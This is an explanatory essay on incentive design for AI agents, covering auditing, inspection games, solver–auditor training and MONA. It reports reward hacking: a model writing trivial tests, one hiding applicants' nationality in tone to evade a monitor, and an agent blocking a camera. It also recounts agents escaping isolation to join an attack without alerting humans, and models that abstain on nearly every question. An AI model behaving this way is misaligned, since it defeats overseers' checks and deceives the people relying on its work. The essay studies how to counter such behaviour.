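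Finding the best set is NP-hard even when each agent adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. But Dütting, Ezra and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a contract earning at least a fixed fraction of the best contract's profit, however many agents there are. It works for *submodular* projects, where an agent adds less as the team grows, and for a somewhat wider class called XOS. The guaranteed fraction is small, though *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) raises it for XOS projects from roughly 1/258 to 1/188.

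These *constant-factor approximations* compare one hidden-action contract with another, so they don't limit how much the principal loses because actions are hidden. In the project where each of *n* agents adds 1/*n* to the chance of success, with 100 agents and a cost of 0.005 each, an agent takes care only if promised half the prize. The principal's best contract therefore pays just one agent. Even an algorithm that found this contract exactly would earn her only 0.005, a hundredth of the 0.5 she would earn if care were visible.

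Aharoni and colleagues prove that for submodular projects the principal's best profit is at least a fifth of the highest welfare among teams whose bonuses add up to no more than the prize. This is consistent with the factor of 100, because in the example no such team has more than two agents, and the best has a welfare of 0.01, only twice the principal's profit. Nearly all of the loss comes from careful teams that she can't afford to motivate.

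### When the agents settle on the wrong equilibrium

So far, the principal has paid just enough for each agent to take care if the others do. In the example where both tasks must succeed, a bonus of 2.67 isn't enough for an agent who expects the other to be careless, so both being careless is also an equilibrium. To rule it out, she has to offer one agent a bonus slightly above 8 and the other slightly above 2.67. The first agent then takes care whatever the other does, and the second takes care because the first will. Her expected bill rises from 3 to 6. In k-implementation, where she could see the agents' actions, she could get the same guarantee without paying anything.

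The principal can pay much less if the agents work in sequence and the second can see what the first did. If the first agent is careless, the second will be too, so a bonus slightly above 2 is enough to make the first take care. The expected total payment falls to just over 2.6, and neither agent is tempted to wait for the other. According to Babaioff and colleagues, Winter has shown more generally that information among peers lowers the principal's costs when their efforts complement each other, but not when they substitute for each other.

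Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, show how to protect against bad equilibria in submodular projects. Given a contract with one good equilibrium, they prove that the agents' shares can be adjusted so that every equilibrium earns the principal at least a fixed fraction of the original profit. This includes *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which agents may randomise or coordinate, and no agent would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. Many agents that learn by trial and error tend towards such equilibria, so the theorem applies to them too. No comparable guarantee is possible for XOS projects.

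The principal might also want agents to randomise whether they take care. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014) shows that this can raise her profit when care is hidden, though by at most a factor of 2 with two agents. The 2025 work proves that the gain is at most a constant factor for submodular and XOS projects of any size, so randomising cannot offset a price that grows with *n*.

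### When agents also know more about themselves

A principal who assigns a task to one of several agents may not know their abilities or costs. In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026) measure how much this reduces her profit. Their *price of incentive compatibility* is the profit of a principal who knows every agent's abilities and costs, divided by the highest profit a principal can make when she has to rely on the agents' reports.

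Suppose a task is worth $100, and the only available contractor is sure to complete it if he makes an effort, which costs him either $20 or $60 with equal probability. A principal who knew the cost would pay exactly that amount and earn $60 on average. A principal who doesn't know it can offer $60 and always earn $40, or offer $20 and earn $80 half the time. Both offers average $40, so the price is 60/40, or 1.5.

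Bollini and colleagues call each combination of ability and cost a *type*. With *N* agents and *K* possible types for each, they prove that the price is at most *NK*. A clairvoyant's profit can't exceed the sum of the contributions from each pairing of an agent with a type. There are *NK* pairings, so at least one contributes at least 1/*NK* of the clairvoyant's profit. The principal can always offer the task to the agent in that pairing, for the smallest payment that an agent of that type would accept.

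They also construct a case in which the price is at least *NK*/8, so the growth is Θ(*NK*). With ten agents and four types each, the loss is at least a factor of 5. The case is artificial, since most agents are almost useless, and each of the other types is twice as common as the next cheaper one but leaves half as much profit. Each type is therefore worth the same to a clairvoyant principal, but if the real principal pays enough to attract the expensive types, the cheap ones can claim the same payment.

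Hidden effort adds nothing to this price, because in their model the task never succeeds without effort, so *p*₀ is zero. The bound grows with the number of applicants because a clairvoyant gains more from having a choice. More applicants don't make the principal poorer, since she can ignore the extra ones. For a single task, the optimal scheme is easy to compute and resembles an auction. With several tasks, there may be no optimal scheme, because the principal can sometimes keep increasing her profit by offering an unattractive assignment ever more rarely for an ever larger payment.

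### Teams of AI agents

A company that keeps records of its AI agents' work can still face the problem of hidden actions, because Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan count an action as invisible if measuring it precisely is impossible or just too expensive. A log would show that an agent ran a test, but not necessarily that it chose one likely to find the fault. The hidden-action results therefore apply more to the quality of the agents' care than to whether they took any.

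The assumption of separate interests may fail in a way that helps the company. The bill is *n*²*c* because each agent expects the others to take care whatever it does. If 30 copies of one model always make the same choice, carelessness lowers the chance of success from 100% to zero instead of to 97%. Each copy then needs a bonus of only 0.001, and the bill falls from 0.9 to 0.03. When actions are visible, this similarity could make good conduct more expensive, because a shortcut might be profitable only if every copy took it.

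Ordinary collusion is also less of a threat here. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan report that under the best contract without randomisation, no group of agents can all gain by being careless together. An agent paid only for success has no reason to welcome a colleague's carelessness. This does not help if the copies share an aim that the project's failure would serve, since the bonuses would then have to outweigh that aim as well as the effort of being careful.

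An AI agent may not mind effort. Care has a cost for it mainly if its reward or budget penalises the extra computing. In that case, the company may be able to lower *c*, the cost of care, by giving agents a separate allowance for tests. The bill is proportional to *c*, so halving *c* halves the bill.

The company also needs to know how much each agent's care matters. With people, it often has to guess, but it can measure this in an AI team by running the same team repeatedly with one agent instructed to skip its checks. In a team of 30, skipping those checks would lower the success rate by about three percentage points, so the company would need about 90 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It can test the agents' abilities in the same way, which should reduce the price of private information, unless a model deliberately does badly on the tests.

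## Auditing: what it costs to keep agents and overseers honest

In the team of 30, the principal could cut her bill by checking each agent only occasionally and paying a bonus to those she found careful. She could also penalize those she caught cheating. How often she has to check depends on how much an agent gains by cheating and how much she can make it lose if caught.

### How often to check

Suppose an agent gains *g* from a harmful shortcut, and the principal audits it with probability *a*. An audit always reveals the shortcut, and the agent then forfeits the gain and pays a penalty *F*. The shortcut is worth (1 − *a*)*g* − *aF* on average and honest work is worth zero, so the incentive constraint holds when

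*a* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

With *g* = 1 and *F* = 9, the principal has to audit 10% of the *n* agents. If an audit costs 2, she spends 0.2*n*, which is 20 for a hundred agents and 200 for a thousand, so the price is Θ(*n*). She collects no penalties to offset it, because nobody cheats.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply the same condition to people who report their own circumstances to get a benefit. One case is the US Supplemental Security Income program, which pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In one of their numerical examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. A false claim to the higher payment gains 1 and costs the claimant 4 if an audit exposes it, so the principal has to audit a quarter of the higher claims. She gains about 1.875 per applicant just above that rate, where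 everyone is honest, but only about 0.25 just below it, where everyone claims the higher payment. An audit budget that falls slightly short therefore achieves little more than no audits.

A fixed number of audits is also less effective when many people lie. With 1,000 applicants in this example, slightly more than 125 audits are enough to deter lying if only the 500 who qualify claim the higher payment. If all 1,000 claim it, 125 audits reach only one claimant in eight, and lying is profitable. Das and colleagues prove that everyone lying remains an equilibrium unless the principal can carry out more than 250 audits, a threshold that grows linearly with the number of applicants. However, she can hold half of these audits in reserve and use them only if she receives more high claims than expected.

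Deciding whom to audit can also be computationally hard. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that when everyone above a threshold score gets the benefit, finding the best audits for a given set of reports is NP-hard in general. A fast method exists exactly when there is a fast way to identify the reports that are certain to be true.

### Large penalties and false accusations

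The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. This suggests that a principal can deter them at lower cost by raising the penalty and auditing less. In the formula, raising the penalty *F* from 9 to 99 cuts the required audit rate from 10% to 1%. The larger penalty costs nothing extra as long as audits are accurate and everyone is deterred.

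Limited liability restricts this. If the principal can take back the gain but nothing more, *F* is zero and she has to audit everyone.

Mistaken audits are a further problem. Suppose that 5% of audits of honest agents wrongly find a shortcut, and those agents pay *F*. Honest work is now worth −0.05*aF*, so the principal has to audit slightly more often to keep it the better choice. For a thousand honest agents and *g* = 1, the figures are:

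| Penalty | Audits, if never mistaken | Audits, with 5% mistaken | Honest agents punished | Total penalties on honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 513 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 9 | 100 | 105 | 5.2 | 47.1 |
| 99 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.53 | 52.1 |
| 999 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 52.6 |

Larger penalties make audits rarer, but they concentrate the burden on fewer honest agents without reducing the total. If the penalty is a fine, the principal gets the money. If it is dismissal, nobody gains what the agent loses, and the principal may have to pay every agent about 0.05 more to accept the risk. Agents who dislike risk would want more than that, especially for a one in 20,000 chance of losing 999.

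### Agents that learn from audits

The deterrence condition identifies which action earns the most reward, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never find it. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies this problem for agents that could report one another. The paper cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the transcripts it reviewed, the evaluator METR found no agent that tried to alert humans.

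In their game, several agents witness each unsafe task, and any one of them can stop it by reporting. The team earns a reward for completed tasks, so a report deprives every agent of that reward, and an auditor fines the agents it catches staying silent. If a task is worth 1 to the team and the expected fines for its four witnesses add up to 1.5, reporting is the better policy, because universal silence earns −0.5 and reporting earns zero.

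Now suppose the four witnesses share one policy, and each independently stays silent with probability *p*. Their expected reward is *p*⁴ − 1.5*p*. At *p* = 1, reporting slightly more often reduces the expected task reward at a rate of 4, because each of the four witnesses can stop the task, but reduces the expected fines at a rate of only 1.5. Training therefore pushes the policy back towards silence unless *p* starts below about 0.72. To move a fully silent team towards reporting, the expected fines have to add up to more than 4.

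Correcting separate policies costs less than correcting a shared one. An expected fine slightly above 1 makes the first witness report, whatever the others do. Once it reports, the task no longer earns anything, so tiny fines are enough to make the other three report. Casheekar and Tangirala prove that, in one family of games with *k* witnesses per task, audits that meet their condition for learning to report cost exactly *k* times as much under a shared policy as under separate ones.

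They also trained small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent, using 24 patterns of tasks and witnesses. Assigning each task's witnesses to different networks reduced the share of unsafe tasks that the team completed by about 34 percentage points, compared with shuffled groups under the same audits. Still, only 9 of 48 runs almost eliminated unsafe completions while finishing at least 90% of the legitimate tasks. When all agents shared one network, none of the 48 runs met both goals if the agents chose independently, but all 48 did if every agent followed one shared random choice. As with the bonuses for careful teams, copies that always act together can be much cheaper to motivate than copies that have the same tendencies but choose independently.

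### The overseer's own incentive

These calculations assume that somebody carries out the audits. If the auditor also responds to rewards, deterrence can undermine itself, because checking agents who behave finds nothing and earns the auditor no reward.

Economists call the interaction between an auditor and the agents it checks an inspection game. Suppose the auditor earns 5 for each shortcut it finds and an audit costs it 1. Auditing is worthwhile only if more than one agent in five cheats. If every agent is honest, the auditor stops auditing, the agents start cheating, and auditing becomes profitable again. When *g* = 1 and *F* = 9, the only equilibrium is for 20% of agents to cheat and the auditor to check 10% of all agents.

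Raising the penalty on agents to 99 doesn't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. The auditor then checks only 1% of agents, and 20% still cheat. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments in which higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. So harsher punishment probably helps somewhat, but less than Becker's argument suggests.

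To reduce cheating, the principal has to change the auditor's reward. A bounty of 100 lowers the share of agents that cheat to 1%, and the expected bounties still come to 0.1 per agent because there are fewer cheats to find. But such a large bounty also gives the auditor a strong reason to accuse honest agents or tempt them into cheating. Penalising false alarms, by contrast, discourages auditing. If the bounty is 5 and the auditor loses 5 whenever it audits an honest agent, auditing is worthwhile for the auditor only when at least 60% of the agents cheat.

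The principal avoids the problem if she can commit to an audit rate and verify that the audits take place, as Das and colleagues assume. When the overseer is another AI model in training, she has to design its reward so that checking is worthwhile.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the rewards should change as both sides learn. They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model for programming. One copy, the *solver*, writes a program or abstains. The other, the *auditor*, reads the program and either abstains or writes a test it expects the program to fail. The researchers then run the program on the benchmark's own tests to check whether it is correct.

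The researchers first assigned a value to each outcome for the principal. A correct program that the auditor accepts is worth 1, a wrong one that it catches 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3, and a wrong program that it misses −1. The rewards for the solver and the auditor are only a means of increasing this value. The researchers prepared eight sets of rewards. The default set gives the solver 0.1 for abstaining. Another gives it 0.55, and a third raises the auditor's reward for catching an error from 1 to 1.7.

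Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, a controller picked one set of rewards, the solver trained for 75 steps, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps. The controller then measured the value to the principal on problems outside the training data. It picked the rewards by *Thompson sampling*, which favours the options with the best results so far but keeps trying those whose value is still uncertain.

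The main measure was the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program, which Agarwal and colleagues call a hallucination:

| Training | Wrong programs submitted |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone, paid 1 for a correct program | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, rewards chosen by the controller | 28.6% |

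The reported 52% reduction is the fall from 59.8% to 28.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, the solver submitted wrong programs for about 57% of tasks, compared with 84% under fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

#### What the reduction cost

Much of the improvement came from abstaining, which can reduce correct answers as well as errors. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of the samples, answered 1.5% correctly and got 1% wrong.

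The solver trained with the controller was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench tasks it had declined, it failed 99% of them, so it lost very few correct answers by abstaining. On the original mixture of problems it failed 86%, so it could have solved about one in seven of the tasks it declined. On LiveCodeBench, a larger share of its submitted programs were correct than for any other model in the comparison, but it solved fewer tasks overall than the solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

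It also scored worse than the untrained model on LiveCodeBench, measured on the principal's own scale. That scale gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for an abstention, so abstaining lowers the score whenever the auditor would have caught the error. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to the change in problem difficulty and suggest recalibrating the values for each new setting.

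The downside of auditing is harder to measure. The auditor caught fewer errors as training went on, mainly because the solver submitted fewer. Training two models took more computing than training one for the same number of steps, since the auditor had to write tests and the researchers had to run them.

#### Whether the auditor mattered

Partway through training with the fixed default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the overseer's problem, in which the incentive to check fades as correct programs become common. That explanation is doubtful, because about 60% of the solver's samples on new problems were still wrong at the end of training. The auditor may instead have learned that abstaining was safe, because the default rewards deducted 2 for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for abstaining on a wrong program.

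The solver also seems to have produced most of the gain. The final solver raised the principal's average value from −0.05 to 0.18 when paired with the untrained auditor. Replacing that auditor with the final one raised it only to 0.21.

It isn't clear that the controller's choices mattered either. It used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times over the 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their values were nearly equal. None of the baselines switched rewards at random, so the benefit may have come from variety rather than good choices. With one training run for each method, the experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can make a small model more selective, but only weak evidence for its keeping an overseer motivated.

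### Paying a person to check a reliable AI

A human overseer has a similar problem when the AI rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a company pays people to check an AI's answers. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a checker who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final answer is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). A checker who accepts every answer without effort is still right 1 − *p* of the time.

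For example, suppose *q*(*e*) = *e* and effort costs the checker *e*²/2. If the company pays *R* for each correct answer, the checker expects *R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2, which is highest at *e* = *Rp*. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, *R* has to be 50 to get an effort of 0.5. The company then pays an average of 49.75 per task for effort that costs the checker 0.125. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 0.1% of the time, *R* has to rise to 500 to get the same effort.

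Bastani and Cachon described this paradox in 2025, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises it in two theorems. The first applies when pay is linear in the number of correct answers and the checker values every dollar equally. To sustain any fixed level of effort, the company must offer expected pay of at least a constant times 1/*p*, even if it verifies only a random sample of the answers.

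The second theorem covers any payment that depends only on which answers are correct and never falls when more answers are correct. If *μ* is the value the checker places on money, expected pay must be at least *μ*⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*)), where the constant *C* depends on the effort required. The required pay therefore grows without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero. This lower bound grows much more slowly than the first. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold but log(1/*p*) only doubles.

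Nonlinear pay can save a great deal. Suppose the company pays a single bonus of about 82 for a batch of 100 answers, but only if all are correct. The checker again chooses an effort of 0.5 and earns the bonus about 61% of the time, so the company pays just under 0.50 per task instead of 49.75. However, the company would have to verify every answer, and a checker who dislikes risk would want higher pay. The saving also shrinks as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.01%, the same scheme costs about 50 per task.

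### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose giving checkers more errors to find. The company deliberately makes the AI's answer wrong on a small share of tasks, ρ, and pays the checker a bonus *b* for each planted error corrected. The checker can't tell which tasks have planted errors, so they put the same effort into every task. In the example, the checker expects a net payoff of ρ*be* − *e*²/2 and chooses effort *e* = ρ*b*, which doesn't depend on how often the AI itself is wrong.

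With planted errors on 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, effort is again 0.5. The company pays the bonus on 5% × 0.5 = 2.5% of tasks, an expected 0.25 per task. If each error costs 2 to prepare, that adds 0.10 per task. Because one task in twenty is now a test, the company also has to pay for about 5% more checking to get the same amount of useful work.

Most of the saving comes from paying only when there was an error to catch. A bonus of 50 for each of the AI's own errors that the checker corrected would also produce an effort of 0.5 and cost 0.25 per task. But the company would have to check everything itself to know where those errors were, whereas it already knows where the planted errors are.

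Becker's argument also applies here. Planting errors on 1% of tasks with a bonus of 50 produces the same effort and the same expected bonus as planting them on 5% with a bonus of 10, and the company has to make only a fifth as many errors. How far the company can take this depends on how large a bonus it can credibly offer and how much the checker dislikes risk.

The errors also have to look natural, or checkers will recognise them and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes. Past mistakes are harder to spot, but their supply is limited. A more reliable AI makes fewer new ones, so the supply is likely to run short where the method is most useful.

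In simulations of labeling survey and protein data, the scheme cost roughly 70% to 80% less than other ways of choosing and paying for labels. The simulated workers responded to bonuses exactly as in the model, so the results don't show how real people would behave.

Planted violations can also keep the auditor in the inspection game auditing when every agent is honest. With a bounty of 5 and a cost of 1 per audit, at least 20% of cases must be planted. With a bounty of 100, 1% is enough. Agarwal and colleagues credit the economist David Rahman with showing in 2012 that occasional tests of this kind can keep a monitor honest. They propose a related method for AI auditors, in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, and the auditor loses reward for errors it missed.

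### Contracts with costly inspection

A company that buys work from an AI provider may not know which model produced it. The provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model, and the company may need an expensive evaluation to find out. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) look for the cheapest combination of payments and evaluations.

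In the simplest example, a good model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2, while a bad one costs nothing and produces worthless work. The company can tell them apart only by an inspection that costs 1. If it always inspects and pays 1 for good work, it spends 2 on work worth 2 and gains nothing. Removing the provider's incentive to cheat therefore costs the entire surplus of 1 that the two could have shared if the company could see which model the provider used.

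In theory, random inspection solves this. The company could inspect 10% of the time, pay 10 if it finds good work, and pay nothing otherwise. The provider still earns 1 on average for good work, inspections cost only 0.1 on average, and the company keeps 0.9. If the company inspects 1% of the time and pays 100, it keeps 0.99. Saig and colleagues prove that a company that can commit to its inspection rate and promise payments of any size can always get as close as it likes to the profit it would make if inspection were free. They consider such contracts unrealistic because the payments become enormous and are almost never made.

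The company may also be unable to commit to inspecting the work. Once it has the work, it would rather skip an inspection that costs 1 and might require it to pay 100. A provider who expects this will use the bad model, just as agents cheat when an auditor has no reason to check.

A limit on payments can also remove the benefit of random inspection. Suppose an inspection can only reduce what the company pays, for example by uncovering bugs. If the company inspects with probability *a*, it has to pay at least 1/*a* for good work that it inspects, and therefore at least 1/*a* for work that it doesn't inspect. Its expected cost is at least 1/*a* + *a*, which is never below 2, so random inspection saves nothing in this example. Saig and colleagues show that random inspection does reduce the cost in some other cases, even with this limit or without commitment.

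The company can often save more by using a cheap signal to decide when to inspect. Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a reference model. The cheap signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the inspection was a comparison by human evaluators. Under the best contract, the company would pay $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. It would inspect every short answer and pay $0.47 if the evaluators preferred it to the reference. The company would keep $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract in which inspection didn't depend on length. That figure assumes that an answer better than the reference is worth $2, and no provider actually worked under the contract.

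The analysis of programming tasks used results from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, with two initial tests and an optional set of eight more. When tests are cheap, the best contract calls for the extra tests if the program passes both initial ones. As tests become more expensive, it calls for the extra tests only after two failures, and eventually not at all.

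## Removing harmful incentives from a training reward

The bonus that stops a forecaster from sabotaging a product costs a company money. If the forecaster is an AI model in training, a similar bonus costs the developer nothing, because the reward is only a number. Many training methods sample several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Adding 10 to every score also raises the average by 10, so training does not change. The developer has to add the constant only once per attempt, because adding it at every step would reward the model for taking longer.

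A bound on payments is therefore little help in estimating the drawbacks of removing harmful incentives in training. The overpayment theorem sets a minimum on what a principal must pay *n* forecasters, and a developer doesn't have to make those payments. The limits on information still apply. A reward that never favours sabotage can't also reward a model for predicting which of two equally bad delays will occur, however large the reward values are. Removing harmful incentives can otherwise lower task performance, weaken learning, or require more computing or supervision.

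### The smallest change to a reward

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who wants an agent to avoid certain actions in certain states. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The designer replaces the original reward *R*₀ with a new reward *R*, under which every policy that scores within ε of the best must avoid the forbidden actions. Subject to that condition, the designer minimises

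‖*R*₀ − *R*‖₂ − λ*ρ*(*π*).

The first term is the size of the edit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards. In the second, *ρ*(*π*) is the score of the agent's policy *π* under the original reward, and λ is the weight the designer gives that score. If several policies are within ε of the best, the designer assumes the agent picks the least useful one.

Suppose a robot can cross a garden over the grass, which earns 10, or by the path, which earns 6, and the designer wants to protect the grass. If the path's reward must exceed the grass's by ε = 0.1, the smallest edit lowers the reward for the grass to 7.95 and raises the reward for the path to 8.05. This edit has a size of about 2.9, compared with 4.1 for changing only one of the rewards. Either way, the robot takes the path, and its score under the original reward falls by 4.

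This calculation is easy when the agent's actions don't affect which states come later, because the designer can treat each state separately. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, as is even finding an edit within a factor of nearly √(|*S*||*A*|) of the smallest, where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions. There can be exponentially many acceptable policies, and the designer has to decide which one to make the best.

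They also give bounds on the total price Φ, which is the size of the edit plus λ times the loss in score. These apply to a slightly stricter problem, in which the designer picks one acceptable policy and makes every near-best policy follow it. Let Δ be the best score with the forbidden actions minus the best score without them. Then

(λ + (1 − γ)/2) Δ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ) Δ + (ε/μ)√(|*S*||*A*|).

Here γ is the discount applied to each later step, and μ is the lowest frequency with which any policy visits a state that it visits at all. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the price is at least 1.05Δ and at most 101Δ plus the last term, which is a wide range. A second pair of bounds replaces Δ with Δ*Q*, the largest sacrifice that the agent has to make in any one state, under the acceptable policy that keeps this figure lowest:

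(λμ + (1 − γ)/2) Δ*Q* ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|*S*|) Δ*Q* + (ε/μ)√(|*S*||*A*|).

The size of the edit matters if the designer pays the agent in money, or is an attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed. A developer can make a large edit as easily as a small one, so the only drawback is the lost score, Δ, which is 4 in the garden. The hardness result also matters much less to a developer, because it concerns finding small edits. In an environment small enough to write down, the developer can compute the best policy without the forbidden actions and penalize those actions heavily.

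In one simulation, an agent moves around a small grid with goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the goal worth 50. The algorithm proposed by Banihashem and colleagues steers the agent to the goal worth 5, because that takes a smaller edit to the rewards than steering it to the goal worth 10. This scores 3.82 on their combined measure, where lower is better, compared with 14.96 for enforcing the acceptable policy that earns the most reward. A developer who could edit rewards freely would choose the goal worth 10.

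### Approving each step instead of rewarding the outcome

A penalty helps only if the developer can recognise the action it is meant to deter. It is often hard to recognise *reward hacking*, in which a model scores highly on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method for cases where the overseer can't tell that anything is wrong.

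In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reward for an action includes the reward it receives later as a result, so an early action that corrupts a later test can increase the model's reward. Under MONA, each action earns only its own immediate reward plus an approval score for how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this score without observing what the action leads to. The model therefore gains nothing by corrupting a later test unless the overseer approves of the step that does it.

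Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first two, the methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

#### Writing tests and then code

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that the program passed. The researchers told the model to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve with training.

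After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its training reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. In an experiment with ten runs of each method, the model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on the thorough tests. Removing the incentive therefore didn't reduce real performance here, because the lost reward didn't reflect useful work.

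#### Deciding on loans

In the second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

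MONA reached roughly that limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it while almost never triggering the monitor, because the model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, but MONA's did not.

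Removing the harmful incentives lowers the reward by up to 0.6, or 30 percentage points of accuracy. All of that reward came from information that the principal didn't want the model to use, so giving it up is a loss to her only if she values accuracy on a biased set of answers.

#### Blocking the camera

In the third task, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the attempt once it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both boxes and score twice. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, while those trained with MONA pushed in one box when the approval scores were accurate.

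In this task, when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval scores, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the right thing less often. Letting it count rewards from several later steps restored its performance, but when it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. A developer can therefore make up for weak supervision by letting the agent look further ahead, but this risks bringing back the harmful incentive.

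#### What MONA gives up

MONA needs an overseer who can judge each step, and the developer can't safely automate that judgment by checking outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to influence that copy through the application's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

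The larger drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, a winning move that top Go players first took for a mistake. They prove that if the approval scores match what an expert would go on to achieve, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It could still fall far short of what ordinary reinforcement learning would find. The experiments give little evidence of how far, because apart from the grid with noisy approval, they didn't include good strategies that the overseer would undervalue.

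MONA also still rewards single-step hacks. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for 2025 systems, where they thought better monitoring was enough. They proposed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

### Making guessing unprofitable

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a model has no incentive to answer "I don't know", because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and basing the penalty for wrong answers on it.

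The penalty follows from the incentive constraint. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses λ. A model with a chance *q* of being right expects *q* − λ(1 − *q*) from answering, which is positive when *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Setting this equal to *t* gives

λ = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The proposal lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that would set the threshold at two thirds.

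The cost is that the model keeps some correct answers to itself. Suppose it faces 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 20% on the other 20:

| Threshold | Penalty | Answered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 80 | 65.5 | 14.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |

The 50% threshold avoids 16 errors and loses only 4 correct answers. Raising it to 75% avoids another 12 errors but loses another 18 correct answers, or 1.5 per error. In general, abstaining on questions with a chance *q* of success loses *q*/(1 − *q*) correct answers per error avoided. At threshold *t*, this ratio is at most *t*/(1 − *t*), which equals the penalty. A developer who sets the penalty at 9 is therefore willing to lose up to nine correct answers to avoid one error.

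#### Models that stop answering

Models trained this way often abstain far too much. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with different rewards for saying "I don't know". With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B declined 41.0% of the questions, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It answered about 49% correctly, compared with at most 67.5% before. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B decline every question.

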